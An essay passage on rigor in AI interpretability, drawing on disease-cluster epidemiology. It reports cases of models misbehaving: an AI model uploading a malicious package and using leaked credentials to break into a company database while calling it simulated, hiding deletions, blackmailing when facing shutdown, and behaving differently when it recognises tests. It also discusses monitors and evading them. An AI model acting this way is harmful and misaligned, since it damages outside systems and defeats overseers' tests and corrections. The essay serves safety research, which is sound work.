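The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that all this was simulated. Anthropic checked that account in several ways, mostly by editing the transcript and running the model again:

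| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | They judged 79% of it to be from real systems. The original model had clearly done so at only 1% of its actions |
| Add signs that the internet was real, just before the decision to upload | The share of runs that said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45% |
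| State outright that the host was on the public internet | No run uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Remind the model which systems it may touch | 90% of runs stopped if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The third row suggests that the belief still mattered somewhat, because the model mostly backed off when it had no room for doubt. So the July explanation was incomplete rather than entirely wrong, but the gap made the model look safer.

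Anthropic also looked at the model's activations. At 234 actions, the model's output explicitly described its environment as simulated, and at 44 of these (19%) the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Using a second tool, Anthropic found that activations associated with words such as "probably" were slightly more common in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of tokens) than in a matched comparison (8.2%).

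Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive, which seems right. To interpret the 19% (44 of 234 actions), we would need to know how often the verbalizer outputs "real" during a simulated exercise. At a rate of 15%, we would expect about 35 such actions, so 44 would be unremarkable. At 2%, we would expect about 5, so 44 would be strong evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

Anthropic had a better comparison for an internal research model involved in another of the incidents. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 responses, the model said it wouldn't but then carried on with the task, and in 10 of these (about 5%) the verbalizer repeatedly described rationalization. The researchers found no such signal in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. How strong this comparison is depends on how many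 times the model stopped. If it stopped only 15 times, a 5% rate would produce no signals about half the time.

The investigation therefore relies mainly on the edited transcripts and the models' words. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although they had also misled it in July.

The verbalizer readings might still have made a good alarm. When Mythos 5 called a payment page simulated but the readings suggested that it took the page to be real, a monitor could have flagged the mismatch for a person to check. If such mismatches are even a few times as common in dangerous sessions as in harmless ones, they could justify a brief interruption, but not telling the public what the model believed.

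### Fixing a problem without fully explaining it

A wrong explanation can also lead a developer to change the wrong part of training. If the engineer blames the penalty for leaving temporary files behind, the team might remove that harmless penalty and keep the task that taught the model to hide deletions. Training directly against the "destroying evidence" feature would be riskier, because the feature might stop activating while the behavior continued, leaving the team unable to use the feature to detect it.

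But developers can sometimes fix a problem without knowing its cause. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, but they didn't become more common as training went on. This suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding the habit. Adding more training tasks aimed at good behavior still reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

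The held-out test matters more here than the explanation. If the behavior becomes less common in new situations, the change probably helped, even if the theory behind it was wrong.

Knowing whether the test resembles real use is harder. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. They may take such action less often in a real situation, or they may mistake a real situation for a simulation as readily as Mythos 5.

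### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Models often seem to recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test may not continue outside it. Anthropic tried to deal with this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes the work. Over the later stages of training, the model became more aware of evaluations, and SAE features related to evaluations became more active. The researchers steered against these features, and against directions made from contrasting pairs of sentences about real and fictional scenarios. The model then less often mentioned that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

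*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind team's essay, reports a rise from 0% to 8%. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of direction, cites this experiment as an influence. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppression also made a Claude Mythos model misbehave more and, in particular, made it more willing to help people misuse it.

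Steering raised the rate from 0% to 8%, but 8% isn't necessarily the true rate, because steering can also change behavior by disturbing the model. If steering just as strongly along unrelated directions also produced 8%, the result would be little evidence about test awareness. Even if those controls stayed near zero, 8% would be the rate for a steered model in those scenarios, which could differ from the rate in real use.

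This kind of experiment is more useful for raising an alarm than for reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding bad behavior during tests. If it is, and the researchers have correctly identified the directions for test awareness, suppressing them exposes the behavior 80% of the time. If the model isn't hiding anything, or the directions represent something else, misbehavior rises 5% of the time anyway. The table compares complete confidence in the directions with 60% confidence:

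| | Directions certainly right | 60% chance they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposing hidden behavior | 80% | 50% |
| Probability of danger if misbehavior rises | 64% | 53% |
| Probability of danger if it doesn't | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Doubt about the directions hardly affects the alarm, since 53% is still far above the threshold. But it more than doubles the danger that remains after a clean result. Even with complete confidence in the directions, that danger is at or just above 2%.

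A second clean result would lower the probability from 2.3% to 0.5% if the two tests were independent. If whatever hid the behavior from the first test also hid it from the second, the probability would be about 2.4%. A model that can recognize one artificial scenario can probably recognize another, so ten similar audits may add little to the first. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as suppression, more realistic prompts and records of real use, would be better.

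Researchers can also test the method on models whose behavior they already know, such as those Hua trained to act differently during evaluations. If suppression exposed the hidden behavior in 19 of 20 such models, finding none in a new model would be more reassuring. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that learned to hide its behavior without anyone intending it might hide it differently.

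Developers usually state their conclusions in words. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers whether a model might misuse its access inside powerful organizations, for example by inserting security flaws into critical code, and rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That may be a fair summary, but "very low" could mean 1% or 0.01%. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as pausing, a pause is justified only when the risk is above about 2%, so either figure is acceptable. If missing it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and 1% is ten times too high.

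### Acting before the cause is known

Health officials can remove a hazard without proving that it caused a cluster. A leaking solvent tank, for example, needs attention whether or not it explains four cases of leukemia. Foster and colleagues advise departments to respond to environmental concerns even when the pattern of cancer doesn't fit. CDC's *About Unusual Patterns of Cancer* describes criteria for further assessment based on the cancers, the related environmental risks, or both.

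Woburn is a good example of early action. Officials closed the solvent-contaminated wells in 1979, before anyone had studied whether the water was linked to leukemia. Closing them was the right decision even if the solvents caused none of the leukemia. The question was still unsettled after the state's follow-up study eighteen years later, and if officials had waited for a clear answer, people might have been drinking the water the whole time.

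Early action can also go badly. In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and the federal government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never spread beyond the base. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the program because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

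Preparing for a pandemic was probably sensible, since even a 2% chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 would have justified spending a lot on vaccine. But making the vaccine and giving it to people were separate decisions, and some advisers had favored storing it until the virus appeared elsewhere. When vaccinations began in October, the virus had gone about eight months without spreading. The plan hadn't changed, even though the danger looked much smaller than it had in February.

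An AI developer can separate its decisions in the same way. Pausing a model and collecting more transcripts is a small step that is easy to reverse, so a suspicious feature may be enough to justify it. Retraining the model in response is more like vaccinating everyone, and should wait for better evidence. The developer should also decide in advance what would end the pause. If it pauses a model whenever the chance of danger is exactly 2%, it will find no danger 49 times out of 50, and colleagues may eventually stop taking the alarms seriously.

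Unlike a health department, which doesn't usually profit from the factory it is investigating, an AI developer often judges the safety of its own product. The developer bears the full loss from a pause, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. If the developer bears only a fifth of that harm, its loss is 10 units instead of 50, and its threshold for pausing rises from 2% to 10%. An alarm with a 5% chance of being real would then make a pause worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

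Outside investigators can help with this because they have less reason than the company to prefer a comforting explanation. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the cybersecurity incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to additional transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR can't make Anthropic adopt the 2% threshold.

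## A protocol for explanations of surprising features

A team that knows how much evidence it needs still has to decide what to check first and when to give up. The CDC has a written three-phase procedure for making these decisions about reported disease clusters, and an investigation can end in any phase.

### How a cluster report ends

The first phase is mostly a conversation. Health department staff fill in the intake form with the caller and note how the caller heard about the cases and whether anyone has raised the same concern before. Foster and colleagues warn that callers may not know where a cancer started. Three people with "liver cancer" may have tumors that spread from the colon, breast and lung. Many inquiries end in this phase, after staff explain how common the disease is and what raises the risk.

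In the second phase, investigators answer the ten questions on the CDC's *Decision Making Form for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*. The counterparts in the right-hand column come from the analogy, not from a published proposal.

| | Question about the cluster | Counterpart for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there more cases than expected? | Is the feature active more often here than in ordinary text? |
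| 2 | Is the difference statistically significant? | Is the difference larger than chance would usually produce? |
| 3 | Do the cases bunch in certain years, or is the rate rising? | Did the activity appear or grow at some stage of training? |
| 4 | Are deaths unusually high? | Does the activity go with harmful behavior? |
| 5 | Are the cases concentrated in one place? | Does the activity occur mainly in one kind of task? |
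| 6 | Do the cancers share causes, and are they raised in or near the area? | Do the passages share something simple, such as a word? |
| 7 | Has anyone raised an environmental concern? | Has anyone named a suspect in the prompt or training data? |
| 8 | Is there a plausible route from the contaminant to the cancer? | Is there a plausible route from the suspect to the activity? |
| 9 | Does earlier research link them? | Have researchers seen a similar link in other models? |
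| 10 | Does the timing fit the time the cancer takes to develop? | Did the suspect come before the feature? |

If all ten answers are no, the case stops, but the department still sends the caller a written summary and keeps the area in its routine monitoring. If the answers to question 1 and at least one of questions 2 to 6 are yes, investigators look further into the cancers. If any of the last four answers is yes, they should consider the environmental data and perhaps involve another agency.

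A department that followed these rules literally could hardly ever close an inquiry. If a caller suspects a factory, the answer to question 7 is yes, and most calls start with an environmental worry. The form also has no rule for a report whose only yes is to question 1, although a district that expects two cases has a 32% chance of more than two when nothing is wrong. Departments therefore have to use judgment, and CDC's *Phased Approach to Respond to Community Inquiries* advises them not to decide on statistical significance alone.

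Question 10 may be the most useful for features. If the "destroying evidence" feature appeared before developers introduced the penalty for leaving temporary files, the penalty didn't create the feature. An engineer can check whether it did by looking for the feature in copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

The third phase, a full study, begins with a feasibility assessment. Investigators work out whether they have enough cases, data, staff and money to get a meaningful answer. If they don't, they can stop, or they can describe the patients in detail and look for anything they have in common. Waiting for better data may not be realistic, since following a population forward can take 10 to 20 years. Even childhood cancers are hard to connect to a place. In one California study of 380 children with leukemia, about 65% had moved between birth and diagnosis.

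If a study is feasible, Foster and colleagues suggest that outside experts review the design and that a committee of residents see the final protocol before work starts. The study may still find nothing, and the department should keep talking to the people who were worried.

### Seven steps for a feature

A protocol for explaining surprising features can follow this structure, but it needs stopping rules that a team could meet. In the table, "published" means interpretability researchers have already proposed or used the step, and "inferred" means the step comes from the comparison with epidemiology.

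| Step | Question | Evidence required | What ends the inquiry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the finding | What did someone notice, and how much did they search? | The first transcripts, and the number of features, layers and settings tried | The feature had an ordinary reason to be active, such as a text about shredding | Inferred |
| 2. Write the claim and its rivals | Which result would separate them? | A dated claim, at least one rival, and a planned test | Nobody can name such a result, or the test needs more data than the team can get | Published, except the feasibility check |
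| 3. Compare with null models | Would the method find this anyway? | The same analysis on at least 20 null models | The null models often score as well | Published |
| 4. Test on held-out data | Does the claim fit cases that didn't suggest it? | New tasks, including near misses | The claim predicts no better than its rival | Published, except the rule that excludes the first transcripts |
| 5. Intervene | Does changing the feature change the behavior? | Steering in both directions, and with comparison features | The comparison features have as large an effect | Published |
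| 6. Have someone else repeat the work | Does the result depend on who did it? | A second team's result, using the written plan but its own tasks and grader | The second team gets a different answer, and nobody can explain why | Mostly inferred |
| 7. Record the outcome | What happened to the claim? | A dated entry, whatever the result | This step closes every inquiry, including those that stopped early | Inferred |

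Much of the previously published part of this protocol comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends using null models, measuring uncertainty, and stating which alternatives remain open. It also mentions preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan in advance. Leavitt and Morcos had already criticized the field for hypotheses with no stated null and alternative outcomes. Researchers have also called for replication, but the rule that an explanation must be replicated before anyone relies on it is a lesson from Sellafield, where the theory about fathers' radiation exposure seemed convincing until other people tested it on other families.

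Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the value of the first step, keeping a good log. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because Anthropic reported these numbers, readers can tell how much it searched before concluding that there were no others as serious. The scan also found all four known incidents, which is modest evidence that it works.

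The second step requires the CDC's feasibility assessment. Suppose the model fully reports its deletions in 60% of runs. An ordinary comparison needs about 350 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, and about 1,500 for a rise to 65%. The engineer's 400 tasks are enough to detect the larger rise if they are independent, but not if they are variations on 20 templates.

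A team has to write down the claim before testing it, but can do steps 3 to 5 in whatever order is quickest. Health departments start with phone calls and registry data because a full study is slow. A steering experiment may take little time, so a team could run it early.

Stopping at the first failure can reject correct explanations. If steps 3 to 6 each pass 80% of correct explanations, and their mistakes are independent, only 41% of correct explanations survive all four. If each step passes 95%, 81% survive. Raising the power of a simple comparison from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more runs, which is usually feasible for a model but often impossible for a disease cluster. Even then, some correct explanations will fail, so the engineer should record a failed claim as "unsupported", not "false". The engineer can revise the claim, but the new version must start again at step 2 with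 new data.

### The emotion result, step by step

Anthropic's finding that steering toward positive emotion made Claude Mythos Preview more destructive is a good example to test the protocol on because it's surprising, experimental and relevant to safety. Anthropic didn't set out to follow these steps, so the gaps below don't mean it broke a commitment.

| Step | Does the published account meet it? | What would fill the gap |
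|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Partly. Anthropic describes a large panel of directions and how it chose them | A ranked list of every direction tried, with any layers or strengths that the team abandoned |
| 2. Claim and rivals | No. The comparison with rumination is an explanation of the result, not a prediction | Written predictions for excitement and gloom, which separate pleasantness from agitation |
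| 3. Null models | Partly. Steering toward caution worked as expected, but the account gives no baseline from unrelated directions | Twenty directions from stories that differ in something irrelevant, such as the weather, at the same strength |
| 4. Held-out data | Partly. Unsteered transcripts showed a similar pattern | New transcripts from the released model, including harmless actions taken without a pause |
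| 5. Intervention | Yes for the effect of steering, but no for deliberation as the route | Add calm while forcing the model to deliberate in every run |
| 6. Repetition | No. Later system cards contain no repeat | An outside team with its own stories, tasks and grader |
| 7. Record | Partly. Anthropic published the result and called the explanation tentative | An entry that lists the separate claims and says which remain untested |

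The account therefore supports a claim about what steering did in these transcripts, but not yet a general claim that good moods make models dangerous. Results from an earlier model are a reason to doubt the general claim. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of test runs in which it learned of its own shutdown. Amplifying a "despair" direction raised the rate, and amplifying calm lowered it.

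The two results don't contradict each other, since they involve different models and different behavior. They may differ because blackmail takes more planning than deleting a file by mistake, but that is another explanation devised after the fact, and it still needs to be written down and tested. Until then, a safety team shouldn't assume that a rule about calm found in one model applies to another. Anthropic has proposed using spikes in directions such as desperation or panic as an early warning. If those directions behave like frustration did in Mythos Preview, the warning might not trigger before the actions that the steering experiment studied.

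An explanation also has to fit the size of the effect. BestHub's *Inside Claude Mythos*, a secondary account, reports that positive emotion reduced deliberation by 2% and increased destructive tool use by 4.5%. Suppose both figures are percentage points of the same runs, and positive emotion never makes the model deliberate more. Even if every run that lost its deliberation turned from harmless to destructive, that would explain only 2 of the 4.5 points, so positive emotion would have to act in some other way as well. This limit doesn't apply if the figures are relative changes, or if deliberation means the length of the text. Anthropic could settle which reading is right by publishing the counts.

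An effect that small is also harder to replicate. If the normal rate of destructive actions is 30%, an outside team would need about 1,700 independent runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 4.5 points. If a team did only 200 runs per condition and detected no rise, that would be very weak evidence against the effect.

### Who should run it

The person who noticed the feature can do the first three steps, since a log and a dated claim limit how much enthusiasm can bias their work. A colleague who hasn't seen the original transcripts should write the tasks for step 4. Step 6 needs another team, preferably outside the company. In brain imaging, research groups given the same data and question have reached different results, so even careful people can't assume their analysis is the only reasonable one.

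Outsiders can already practice on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained verbalizers for several popular ones. But checking an explanation of a Claude or GPT model requires access to its activations, and often to an unreleased version of the model.

Some outsiders now have much better access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and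 ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements could make step 6 possible, but neither was designed for it. An OpenAI agreement might not cover repeating an interpretability result. METR's main strength is testing what models do, and it didn't discuss activations in its report on the Hugging Face breach. Transluce and Goodfire know more about models' internals, but OpenAI has reportedly discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, which could compromise Goodfire's independence as an assessor. METR also lacks the regulatory backing that bank examiners have.

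An outside team should use its own tools where it can. If METR repeated the emotion experiment with Anthropic's stories, directions and grader, it could catch an error in the analysis but not a flaw in the stories.

Preparing for outside review can turn up missed evidence. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. Evaluators can still criticize the companies they depend on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's questions about the methodology of risk reports alongside the search for embedded evaluators.

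### A register of explanations

All US states have cancer registries, which record cases whether or not anyone suspects a cluster. Investigators use them to check the cases a caller reports and to calculate expected counts. The closest counterpart for models would be a database of how often each feature is active in ordinary text. A register of explanations would instead record the claims people make about features, but it would share the most important property of a cancer registry, which is that interesting cases get no special treatment.

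The CDC also has a small version of this. It invites states to send in their intake forms, without personal details, so that federal staff can look for wider patterns and count the inquiries. Foster and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1,000 suspected clusters a year, but the answers to their survey add up to roughly 400, unless the few busiest agencies receive far more than the rest. Given this uncertainty about how many inquiries health departments receive, interpretability researchers shouldn't expect to remember how many explanations they have dropped.

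An entry could be short, giving the claim in its original form, the main rival explanation, the size of the search, the last step completed and the result. It should also list what the result doesn't cover, because people tend to drop qualifications when they repeat a finding. For example, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, presents the emotion result as one of three "causal mechanisms" and describes a direct path from emotion through deliberation to destruction. *White-Box Interpretability*, on the same site, is more careful and calls the emotion directions "causally relevant to behavior", which the steering results support.

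For open models, Neuronpedia would be a natural host, since it already publishes feature labels and researchers' interactive demonstrations. Private models are harder because developers won't want to reveal unreleased work, and a public list of the features that detect deception could help someone train a model to avoid them. Cancer registries have a similar problem. A table for a small town can identify a patient, so they withhold the details and publish totals for larger areas. Embedded evaluators could likewise check the full entries privately and publish only how many explanations were proposed, tested and supported.

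A developer could still cheat by logging only the explanations it expects to succeed. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered at the start. Evaluators could apply a similar rule to system cards and treat any explanation the developer hadn't logged in advance as exploratory, however good its evidence looked.

### Speed and exploration

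The most practical objection to the protocol is that it slows urgent work. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate models that have attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and a team running such an investigation may not have weeks to spare.

Most of the delay is avoidable. A developer can pause a model before anyone has explained its behavior, because the threshold for a pause is low. Null models take little compute, and researchers can often reuse saved activations. But rushing causes problems. Anthropic's wish to disclose the cybersecurity incidents quickly contributed to the missed transcripts and to an explanation that the company withdrew about six weeks later.

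Step 6 is an exception. METR's initial investigation of those incidents will last eight weeks, and a decision about releasing a model might come sooner. The developer can still use the explanation, as long as the developer says that nobody else has repeated the work and treats the explanation as weaker for that reason. If the explanation supports a claim that a model is safe, this may mean delaying the release, which is worth doing when the explanation is the main evidence.

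Another worry is that so many rules will discourage exploration. A commenter on an essay by Smith and colleagues argued that it's nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The same could be true of a strange feature that someone finds while browsing.

Researchers shouldn't have to follow the protocol or use null models when they are only browsing features. They can share early results if they clearly label them as preliminary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The update says to treat such results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, which is about the right standard for a newly found feature.

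The objection is still partly right, because researchers have to start the log during exploration. A researcher who decides on Friday that a feature is important can't reliably reconstruct how many others they looked at on Monday. Software could count the searches automatically, which would remove most of the work. But a long list of failed ideas would still be embarrassing, and people who fear that may propose only safe ideas. A register should therefore publish rates for teams and methods rather than scores for individuals.

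### Practical tasks as a test

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team judge work by whether it helps with a "proxy task" rather than by whether an explanation is correct. A proxy task is a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a larger safety goal. The team recommends trying simple methods first, limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks, and then finding a task that can validate the findings.

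The team came to this partly through disappointment with SAEs, which it spent much of 2024 working on. It measured progress by how accurately a sparse set of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. The team learned more from finding that classifiers built from SAE features performed poorly on unfamiliar text, which helped persuade it to give SAEs lower priority. It might have taken much longer to reach the same conclusion with a protocol that checked feature labels one at a time.

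Their favorite example is suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, although the researchers understood very little about how the model recognized tests.

This objection succeeds for fixes and alarms, which can work without a correct explanation. It's weaker when people rely on the explanation itself. For example, a useful monitor doesn't establish that a model attacked because it thought the target was simulated. A practical task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lied more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favorable review, makes this its main criticism, because a proxy task may drift further from the goal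 the harder people optimize for it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even a useful-looking result needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty. The DeepMind team seems to accept at least part of this. In its worked example, it says a core difficulty is checking that suppression has revealed test-aware behavior and not a side effect of the steering.

The two approaches overlap, because the DeepMind team also counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. For example, it suggests finding the smallest change to a prompt that should stop a model from acting deceptively, then testing whether it does. That test would work well as step 4 or 5. A team with limited time should probably choose its most important practical problem first, as DeepMind recommends, and use the full protocol only for explanations that would change what it does about that problem.

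### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, whereas a tumor doesn't shrink because an epidemiologist is studying it. This is a serious problem for the protocol because steps 3 to 6 all involve tests. In the 400 cleanup tasks, the model could report every deletion only because the databases a colleague invented look fake.

Epidemiologists have a milder version of this problem, since people react to being studied even though their tumors don't. Parents who believe a factory made their child ill may search their memories harder than other parents, and remember more smells and spills. The usual remedy is to rely on records made before anyone suspected anything, such as birth certificates and payroll lists.

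Interpretability researchers have similar records. Training data don't change when someone searches them, and transcripts of ordinary use were recorded before anyone asked the question. Researchers can also cut off a real transcript just before the important action and let the model continue, as Anthropic did in the emotion experiment. Most of the context is then real work, so it looks real. Finally, they can compare results with and without suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and treat a large difference as a reason to distrust the tests.

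None of this fully answers the objection. Old transcripts show only situations that have already occurred, and may not include rare or dangerous ones. A continued transcript can still contain clues that it's a test, and suppression may use the wrong directions. Step 6 doesn't help if the model also recognizes the second team's tests, because that team will see the same good behavior. The objection matters most for explanations that a developer wants to use as evidence of safety.
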